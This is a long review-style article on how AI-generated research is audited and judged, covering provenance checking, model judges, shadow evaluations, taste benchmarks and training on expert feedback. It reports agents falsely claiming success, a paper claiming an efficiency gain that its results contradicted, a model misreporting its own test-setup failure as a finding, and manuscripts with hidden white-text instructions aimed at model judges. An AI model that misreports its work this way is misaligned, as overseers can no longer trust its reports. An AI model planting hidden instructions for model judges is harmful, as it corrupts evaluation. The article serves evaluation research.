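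A rerun means running a paper's code again and comparing the result with the reported one. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 188 code repositories published by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, 33 reproduced their reported numbers. But in eight of those 33, the code contradicted the paper, which a rerun alone would not have revealed. Only 25 of the 188 repositories, or 13%, reproduced their numbers with code that did not contradict the paper.

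A report can substantially contradict its own code. One report credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but its code used a different one, and rerunning the code would not reveal the discrepancy.

The reported numbers that failed to reproduce are not necessarily wrong. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so only the final evaluation stage could run. Shen and colleagues recorded this case as blocked rather than as a mismatch.

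Their own auditing system, ReAgent, first compares a paper's claims with the code and then runs the experiments. It caught 23 of the 28 repositories whose code contradicted the paper, including seven of the eight that would have passed a rerun. Its published accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. An audit method by Luo and colleagues, adapted for the comparison, caught all 28 but flagged 94 of the 96 repositories in total, so its warnings are almost useless.

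A replication is more demanding than a rerun. Someone writes new code from the paper's description or collects new data, then checks whether the result holds without the original files. This can expose a coding error that a rerun would repeat, but it can take as much work as the original study.

Outsiders can rerun an experiment only if its developers release the files. Developers released code for most of the 24 research systems in Ding and colleagues' audit, but they released random seeds or execution traces for only nine. Without these, an outsider who gets a different result can't easily tell whether the difference comes from an error or from chance. Developers released prompts for 17 systems and disclosed how they had selected the reported results for 16. The audit did not test whether the code runs, and the AutoSOTA repositories suggest that the code in many releases would not.

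### Tracing a number to its source

Whether a paper correctly reports a recorded result is a question of *provenance*, the link between a reported result and the run that produced it. Answering it doesn't require rerunning the experiment, which can be expensive. Searching the agent's files for the number fails as a check because most unsupported numbers in agents' papers are real values with the wrong label. In the hand-labeled sample from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this method accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers.

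They therefore built a checker that also tests whether the number's surroundings match. It uses fixed rules and no language model, and it works in five steps:

1. It extracts from the paper every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also saves the words around the number or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the paper itself, the code and any notes, since a number that the agent typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
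3. It scores each match by the words it shares with the paper. If the claim has m distinct words, the file entry shares s of them, and the two have t distinct words in total, the score is s/√(t × m). With m = 9, s = 3 and t = 10, the score is 3/√90 ≈ 0.32.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, numbers that differ slightly from the reported one. For 0.8749, these are 0.8739, 0.8741 and so on up to 0.8759, leaving out 0.8749 itself.
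5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of all ten decoys. Otherwise it abstains.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so it certified the number. Another sentence reported a result of 0.1000 for a component called an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The checker abstained, and the human annotators also judged that the number came from the wrong source.

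Matching words catches real numbers with the wrong label, and the decoys catch numbers that match by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the checker values known to be wrong, it accepted 18.9% of them using the word score alone and 1.3% when it also used the decoys.

The checker certified 85 numbers in the labeled sample, and the annotators could trace 78 of them (92%) to the right source. But the checker certified only 23% of the results when the sample is weighted to represent the papers as a whole.

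A number that it doesn't certify may still be correct. It abstained on 126 numbers in the sample, and the annotators traced 80 of those, more than half, to the right source. Some came from sentences that reported several results, which diluted the word score. Others came from tables with so many similar values that the decoys matched equally well.

A certified number can also be used to support a false conclusion. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a project in which an agent tried to reduce the compute needed for training. Its method raised accuracy but used more compute. The project's paper claimed better efficiency anyway, citing accuracy as the main evidence. That claim would be false even if every accuracy figure were traceable. Rasheed and colleagues want agents to record which evidence supports or contradicts each claim, as well as what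 they ran. They also propose measuring how much effort an audit takes, since a complete record is of little use if nobody has time to follow it.

### Blocking claims that have no record

A system can also require evidence before it lets an agent report success. Ruiying Chen's *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a system that does this with two gates. Before work begins, the approval gate checks that the task specifies what evidence it must produce. The verification gate then looks for that evidence in MLflow, a program that records experiments. All of the agents' claims of success were false without the gates, 25% were false with only the verification gate, and none were false with both.

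The gates are designed to stop any claim that lacks the required record, so the zero is not very surprising. They show that simple rules can block unsupported claims of success with little overhead, but they can't establish whether an experiment was well designed or whether its result supports the paper's conclusion.

### Model judges

A language model can judge claims that fixed rules can't handle, and it can work with less orderly records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions, excerpts and candidate sources that the human annotators had seen, and compared it with the checker. The table covers the 129 labeled numbers that they had not used to tune any method. Of these numbers, 94 were traceable.

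| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable | Not traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers, but in the full labeled sample it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with seven for the checker. All 19 were real values from the wrong source. The two methods work best together. The checker can certify the numbers it recognizes, and Claude can help decide which of the rest a person should check first.

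Judging a whole paper is harder than judging one number, and a model may examine only part of it. In *Into the Unknown*, the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, applied only about 2.4 criteria on traceable numbers to each paper, though the papers averaged about 147 numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers and only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly and is less careful with the rest, but they have not labeled enough of its numbers to be sure.

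Papers can also include text meant to manipulate a model judge. Ding and colleagues describe manuscripts with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background, that a human reader would not see but a model might follow. Even an unbiased judge is vulnerable because the paper it evaluates is part of its input.

A paper's verdict can depend on which model judges it, even without any manipulation. GPT-6 Astra passed six of the 30 papers that Claude Opus 5.5 regraded on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. Both judges were consistent when they graded the same paper again, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. They agreed on 81% of the individual integrity criteria, but since both passed most criteria, they would have agreed on about 70% by chance.

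Claude was most lenient toward papers by Anthropic's own models, though the difference between developers was not statistically significant. The two judges ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain part of their disagreement. No human experts have judged the 438 criteria on which the two disagreed, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was too strict or Claude too lenient.

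## How well can people and models judge research that has no automatic check?

Even if every number in a paper traces to the right run and the code does what the text describes, a reader still has to decide whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiments could answer it and whether the conclusion follows. Fujimura's five AI-written studies had unusually strict records but still received mixed reviews. Two models that had taken no part in the research, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every final paper twice. Out of 5, they gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that the study's design made its main answer partly predictable. Neither model clearly recommended any of the papers for a conference's main program.

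### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their six-day experiment a *shadow evaluation* because each agent shadows the human researchers who grade it. Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is on whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality traits as directions in its parameter space, and the other is on the search for a data-drift detector. The human researchers had spent months on these questions, so they could tell a new idea from a borrowed one. Nguyen recognized the second agent's proposed detector as either one earlier group's method or part of another's.

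The graders rejected both papers and were confident in their verdicts.

| | Personality traits | Data drift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Tracing the numbers would not have exposed the main faults. The first agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formal or technical prose, and measured the trait by counting words from a matching list. Africa objected that this was potentially circular, since a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The second agent's detector scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Both figures may be accurate, but the score on real data undermines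 the case for using the detector.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five ways in which the agents failed:

- They misjudged the standard for publishable research. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings.
- They responded uncreatively to problems. When a reviewer criticized the design, they added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of building a better experiment.
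- They did not backtrack far enough. The data-drift agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources poorly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

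The agents did better at the start of the project. Both graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the data-drift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, nearly all the failures recurred, so they were not limited to one model or tool. This agent did find a dataset with real drift but mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

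Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents succeed at open-ended research. The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also says it is known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself and lead to runaway superintelligence. The team writes in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, that it would like future evaluations to include collaborators who disagree with it.

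These biases cast more doubt on the diagnosis of five failure modes than on the graders' verdicts. The graders gave specific reasons for rejection, and the agents' own reviewers found many of the same faults. The diagnosis depends more on interpretation, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early conclusion. The study also covers only models available by July 2026, and it did not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

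### Self-reviews that never recommended acceptance

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. In at least 15 rounds of revision, none of these self-reviews recommended acceptance. They also included several of the graders' objections, such as Africa's that the personality traits were "hand-picked", and the question of how a fixed word list could measure verbosity.

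These agents received fairly accurate criticism but made poor use of it, unlike the coding agents in earlier experiments, which had overrated their own solutions. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities, because they gave similar weight to the fatal flaws and the many minor ones listed in the reviews. The agents also gave too much weight to praise. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other reviewers were much more negative.

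The self-review rejected both papers every time, but this does not prove that it can recognize good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected everything would have had the same record. A proper test would include strong papers and count how many the self-review wrongly rejected. Its standards may also have been too low, because it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts scored as a reject and a strong reject.

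### Choosing between proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested the narrower skill of picking the better of two research proposals. For each motivating question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for AI safety experiments. Four experienced safety researchers scored all three proposals for a question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences about which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

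The estimate of human performance uses scores drawn at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. These scores agreed with the label on which proposal was better 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5, the best model.

Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on general tests of agents, were near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

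Errors in the researchers' labels would not explain the gap. If each pair has a right answer and two experts each find it independently with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 77% agreement implies that q is about 87%. A model that is right with probability m matches such labels with probability 0.87m + 0.13(1 − m). Setting this equal to 60% gives m ≈ 64%. Allowing for label errors therefore widens the gap from 17 percentage points to about 23.

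Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and was right on 69% of them. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. The experts may have cared more about whether the experiment would work or teach them anything.

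A reader who commented on *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair to both the researchers and the model. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores. The labels also record preferences rather than results, and *rTaste* (2026) notes that people's judgments of an idea can change when someone carries it out.

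*rTaste* gave agents a new paper and asked each for five inexpensive follow-up experiments. Three language models audited the proposals, and about three in five of those from the larger models met their standard. The agents were not as good at judging their own proposals. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent running the same model.

### Voting among model judges

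Since model judges are cheap, a developer could ask several and go with the majority. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%.

It would take 13 such judges to reach 77%.

Models are unlikely to be this independent, because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. If all five judges always gave the same verdict, they would be no more accurate than one. Suppose instead that they give the same verdict on half of the pairs, because they react to the same feature, and that this verdict is right 60% of the time. On the other half, they err independently and the majority is right 68% of the time. Overall, the majority is then right in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 68% = 64% of cases, so half of the gain from using five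 judges disappears.

Voting can make judgments less accurate when the judges share a bias. If Fable 5 really was right on only four of the 18 same-question pairs, or 22%, a majority vote of five independent judges with that accuracy would be right only about 7% of the time. A developer would gain more from judges that make different mistakes than from more copies of the same judge.

### What a measurable target changes

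Agents look much stronger when every experiment ends in a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight new AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code, which kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

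Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the benchmark. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about one-thirtieth the average cost of a human attempt.

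The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at matching a good human result, but their progress beyond it has been slower. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that they chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily verified results.

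Agents at Anthropic did similarly well on safety problems that researchers already knew how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had chosen the ten failures and decided how to measure them, which is much of the judgment that open-ended research requires.

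A score lets an agent with mediocre judgment succeed by testing many ideas, as long as the score measures what the researchers care about and the agent does not mistake a lucky run for an improvement. Suppose that one of 16 ideas works. An agent that can test all 16 against a reliable score will find it every time. Without a score, the agent might compare the ideas in a knockout tournament, in which the good one has to win four rounds. A judge that is right in 60% of comparisons would pick it with a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%, compared with 6% for a random choice. Even at 77% accuracy, the chance is only 35%.

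This also reconciles the results of *TasteVal* and *TASTE*. In *TasteVal*, a model that chose a bad experiment got a low score and could try something else. In *TASTE*, it had to predict which proposal an expert would prefer and got no feedback. The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of experimental results, but no score to show whether they were working toward an interesting answer.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

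Epoch AI tested models on its own day-to-day work, which includes both well-defined and open-ended tasks. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

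An employee may need more than 35% of the usual time to finish work that scored 65%, because the models may have met the easier criteria and someone still has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A provenance check would have passed the 22% figure because the count was correct, so recognizing the mistake required asking why the runs had failed.

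Newer models also fell short in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models did any task as well as Epoch expects from an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

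They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. An agent with this bias can submit its own draft even when a better one is available. The bias also makes it risky to let a model judge a comparison that includes its own work.

Epoch's tasks come from one small organization, whose staff set the standard and graded the work. The tasks still usefully complement the shadow evaluations, because employees know what they would accept from a colleague. Models have also met that standard on simpler work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

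### The limits of human review

Companies still seem to leave the largest research decisions to people. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But human judgment is a noisy standard. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed on only an estimated 53% of preferences before discussing them. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only confident judgments were counted, and to 77% when the scores also had to differ clearly, so the 77% figure describes cases that humans found relatively easy. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

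In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured disagreement among its reviewers by sending some papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of all the papers and the second is a share of the accepted ones. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, with 125 in common, each accepts 125 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 of the 1,000.

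This makes conference decisions a weak test for a model judge. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that predicted such decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for humans. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. In the example of 1,000 papers, the second committee accepts 50% of the papers that the first accepted and rejects 83% of those that the first rejected, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67%. The automated reviewer thus did about as well as another committee, although its papers came from a different conference. This does not show that either can reliably recognize good research.

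Hiding the author's identity, a common way to reduce bias, works poorly with AI-written text because reviewers can often recognize it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts read 32 research proposals and correctly identified 79% of the AI-written ones and 72% of the human-written ones. A reviewer who dislikes AI-written research could therefore often penalize it, and would sometimes penalize a human by mistake. In one case in *IdeaTaste* (2026), the reviewer mistook a human paper from 2026 for AI work and rated it below two AI-written proposals.

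*IdeaTaste* also found that reviewers had the lowest expectations for AI proposals with no counterpart in human research, and it concludes that these are weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That may well be right, but reviewers who favor familiar ideas would produce the same pattern. The only way to find out is to carry out some of the proposals.

Careful human review is also scarce. Analyzing the agents' logs in the shadow evaluations took more than 100 hours, on top of the days that the experts needed for grading. Conference reviewers may have only a few hours for a paper, often on a subject outside their expertise, and the number of submissions has grown exponentially. Agents add to the load because they can write papers cheaply. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 gives reviewers 20 more papers to read and has an 88% chance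 (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one acceptance to announce.

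## How could a few expert judgments train a model to do research?

Experts can't score enough attempts for reinforcement learning, but they could comment on a small sample of a model's work. Developers could then turn the comments into a *proxy reward*, an automatic score used in place of the experts' judgment during training. Whether this works depends on how much a model can learn from each judgment and how long the proxy stays accurate as the model learns to score well on it.

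### How much a verdict can teach

A single verdict on a long piece of work is a *sparse* signal. Suppose a research project takes 2,000 steps and an expert then accepts or rejects it. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the expert accepts only 5% of projects, the average falls to about 0.29 bits, because most verdicts are predictable rejections. If the expert instead answers ten yes-or-no questions at each of five checkpoints, the 50 answers carry at most 50 bits.

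*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this limit applies to the most common training methods. Everything the model learns about the quality of an attempt comes through one number, the *advantage*, which measures how far the reward was above or below average. By this count, a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits. An expert who spent one working day on each verdict would need about 1,280 years to provide as many. The limit may not apply to other kinds of algorithms, such as those that also learn to predict what they will observe. A model can also learn much less than the limit allows, and it learns nothing if it never succeeds, because every attempt then gets the same reward.

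A single verdict also doesn't show which steps were responsible for it. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, cites a setup in which programming agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Common methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, so in a failed attempt, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Over many attempts, these errors in credit partly cancel out, because sound steps also occur in successful attempts. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that the signal for each step becomes sparser and noisier as tasks get longer.

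The most direct way to measure a step's effect is to restore the exact situation before it, try a different action and compare the final results. In a research project, each comparison would mean finishing the project again. Reading the transcript is no substitute for these comparisons. Zhang constructs a case in which the same records could appear whether the action helps or does harm, because a hidden factor determined which action the agent took.

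Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that take less work. *TRCA* (2026) points out that human labels for individual steps are expensive, while automatic ones often require many repeated runs. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites the turns it considers critical whenever it summarizes its progress. The training program compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task and uses the comparison to adjust their credit. This method outperformed the strongest comparable ones on difficult search and research tasks, but it still depends on a correct final verdict on each attempt.

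More feedback helps only if it is correct and not redundant. If a judge answers balanced yes-or-no questions and makes random errors, each answer carries about 0.53 bits when the judge is right 90% of the time, 0.22 bits at 77% and 0.03 bits at 60%. Fifty answers at 60% accuracy would carry at most about 1.5 bits, little more than one reliable answer. Systematic errors are worse because they repeatedly train the model to make the same mistake.

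Redundant criteria repeat the same judgment. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe generic criteria such as "well-organized" that appear in the rubrics for many tasks. A model can satisfy them all by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains.

### Learning from comments

A written comment can identify an error, name a broken rule or suggest a correction. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that comments contain more information than a score and are easier to produce than a full demonstration.

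SDPO, the method that the agents in InnovationEval had to beat, uses a comment on a model's answer to assign credit to individual tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question, then show it the feedback and recalculate how likely it would be to write each token of its original answer. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its credit is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the credit is zero. In one example, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback, the probability fell for only a few tokens, which showed where the mistake was.

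SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of the usual method, and it matched that method's final result with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed software tests, which are more dependable than an expert's opinion of a research idea.

### The expert validation loop

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to train models on expert comments when no automatic verifier exists. In outline, it works as follows:

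1. Sample some outputs from the current model.
2. Have an expert comment on a few of them.
3. Build a proxy reward from the comments, either by adding guidance to a model judge's instructions or by fine-tuning the judge.
4. Train the model against the proxy for a while.
5. Have the expert rate a small sample of new outputs. If expert-rated quality is still rising, return to step 4.
6. If it has stopped rising, stop training and return to step 1 for fresh comments on the model's latest work.

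The expert's ratings in step 5 are meant to catch *over-optimization*, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in an experiment where a large model played the part of the human judge. During reinforcement learning, the improvement in true quality followed the formula

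d × (α − β × ln d),

where d is a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. The table uses invented values, α = 2 and β = 1, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 2 for each unit of distance.

| Distance d | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.2 |
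| 8 | 16 | −0.6 |

True quality peaks near d = 2.7, and by d = 8 the model is worse than when it started. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement.

The formula also suggests why fresh comments help. One round of training to a distance of 4 raises true quality by 2.5. Four rounds of distance 1, with an updated proxy each time, would raise it by 4 × 2 = 8. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds are very short.

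Yang, Guo and colleagues observed a similar curve in 2026. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a cheap model judge and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps on a separate medical test. Using the stronger judge throughout would have cost 20 times as much. The stronger judge's scores for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's scores climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell about 22 points from their peak.

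To reduce over-optimization, they ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. With about half the criteria ignored, the decline on science questions shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

Some flaws in a proxy are harmless. If it rates every output ten points too high, the ranking stays correct and training still favors the better ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the harmful errors are those linked to the behaviors that training rewards, such as a preference for confident wording.

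### Testing the loop on stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tried the loop on two tasks, with language models in place of human experts. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a proposal for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly, and the experiment small enough for one researcher to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized each plan and scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher. The proposals came from two research training programs. Ye and Benton used about 300 for training and 60 for testing.

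The proxy judge started as the same model as the one in training. To measure the loop's success, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They then calculated

performance recovered = (score after proxy training − starting score) / (score after direct expert training − starting score).

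For Haiku, recovering 100% therefore means gaining about 18 points in Opus 4.5's ratings, and recovering 35% means gaining about six. Even recovering 100% does not mean that Haiku plans research as well as Opus, or that its experiments would succeed. The maximum also depends partly on judgment, because Ye and Benton stopped direct training by hand when the outputs became too uniform.

| Proxy judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
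|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric based on expert comments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples for each task in the instructions | About 35%, with about 5,000 expert samples | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on expert comments and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

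Changing the judge's instructions saved more expert effort than any other method but had limited results. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Each rubric drew on only ten graded examples, but choosing the best rubrics took another 800 expert ratings for stories and 960 for research plans. Later rounds of rubric writing brought little improvement on either task.

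Fine-tuning worked much better, and the written comments were important to its success. A proxy fine-tuned only on the expert's scores for stories became over-optimized within 200 steps in every round, even with the largest set of samples. A proxy trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. Choosing the outputs that seemed most informative for the expert to comment on did not produce better rubrics or examples than choosing outputs at random.

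Fresh comments also helped. Ye and Benton trained a new model from scratch with each of the proxies from successive rounds on the story task. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full performance gain, but the first, which had learned only from comments on the untrained model's stories, did not.

The loop still needs a lot of expert work. The lighter fine-tuning setup for research plans began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At one critique an hour, a human expert would need about a year and a half of full-time work to write the first 3,000. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. Opus and Haiku come from the same developer, so Opus's judgments may be easier for Haiku to imitate than those of human researchers.

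### Feedback during a task

Comments can also improve a piece of work without any training. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Three models each wrote reports on 50 tasks, and a model judge graded the reports against expert-designed rubrics. The agents then revised their reports after either reflecting on their own work or receiving *process-level feedback*, which described gaps in how they had done the research, such as topics that needed more depth or better kinds of sources they could have consulted.

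The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of feedback added roughly 8 to 15 points, while self-reflection added at most 2.4. The agents searched more when they reflected on their own work, but they didn't target the right gaps. Feedback raised one report, on deepfake detection, from 50 to 79 points by directing the agent to primary legal texts and specific detection systems. Another report, on finance, fell from 14 to 10.1 because the agent couldn't find a quarterly cash-flow figure that several calculations depended on.

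The gains did not reliably accumulate. In its second revision, GPT-4.1 met 219 criteria it had missed but lost 281 it had met. The agents' software rewrites the whole report each time, and GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its earlier citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% and continued to improve, though it used far more computation.

These gains may be larger than a human adviser's comments would produce. The model that wrote the feedback had access to the rubric criteria that each report met and failed, and the judge used the same rubric to grade the revision. Sabharwal and colleagues told the feedback model not to repeat the criteria, but its feedback could still draw on them.

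The agents also learned nothing lasting, because feedback during a task doesn't change the model's parameters. Training a model on such exchanges may not be enough either, since Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a first attempt, a comment and a revision mostly improved the revision. To improve the first attempt, they trained the model to produce its revised answer without seeing the comment, or to predict the comment. On reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, both methods outperformed standard training.

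### What the loop takes for granted

The loop needs experts who can recognize good research. The best evidence that they can comes from *TASTE*, where safety researchers usually agreed on the clearer choices between proposals, though their first impressions often differed. A proxy trained on thousands of comments can average out random disagreements, but it will learn any bias that the experts share, such as a preference for familiar ideas.

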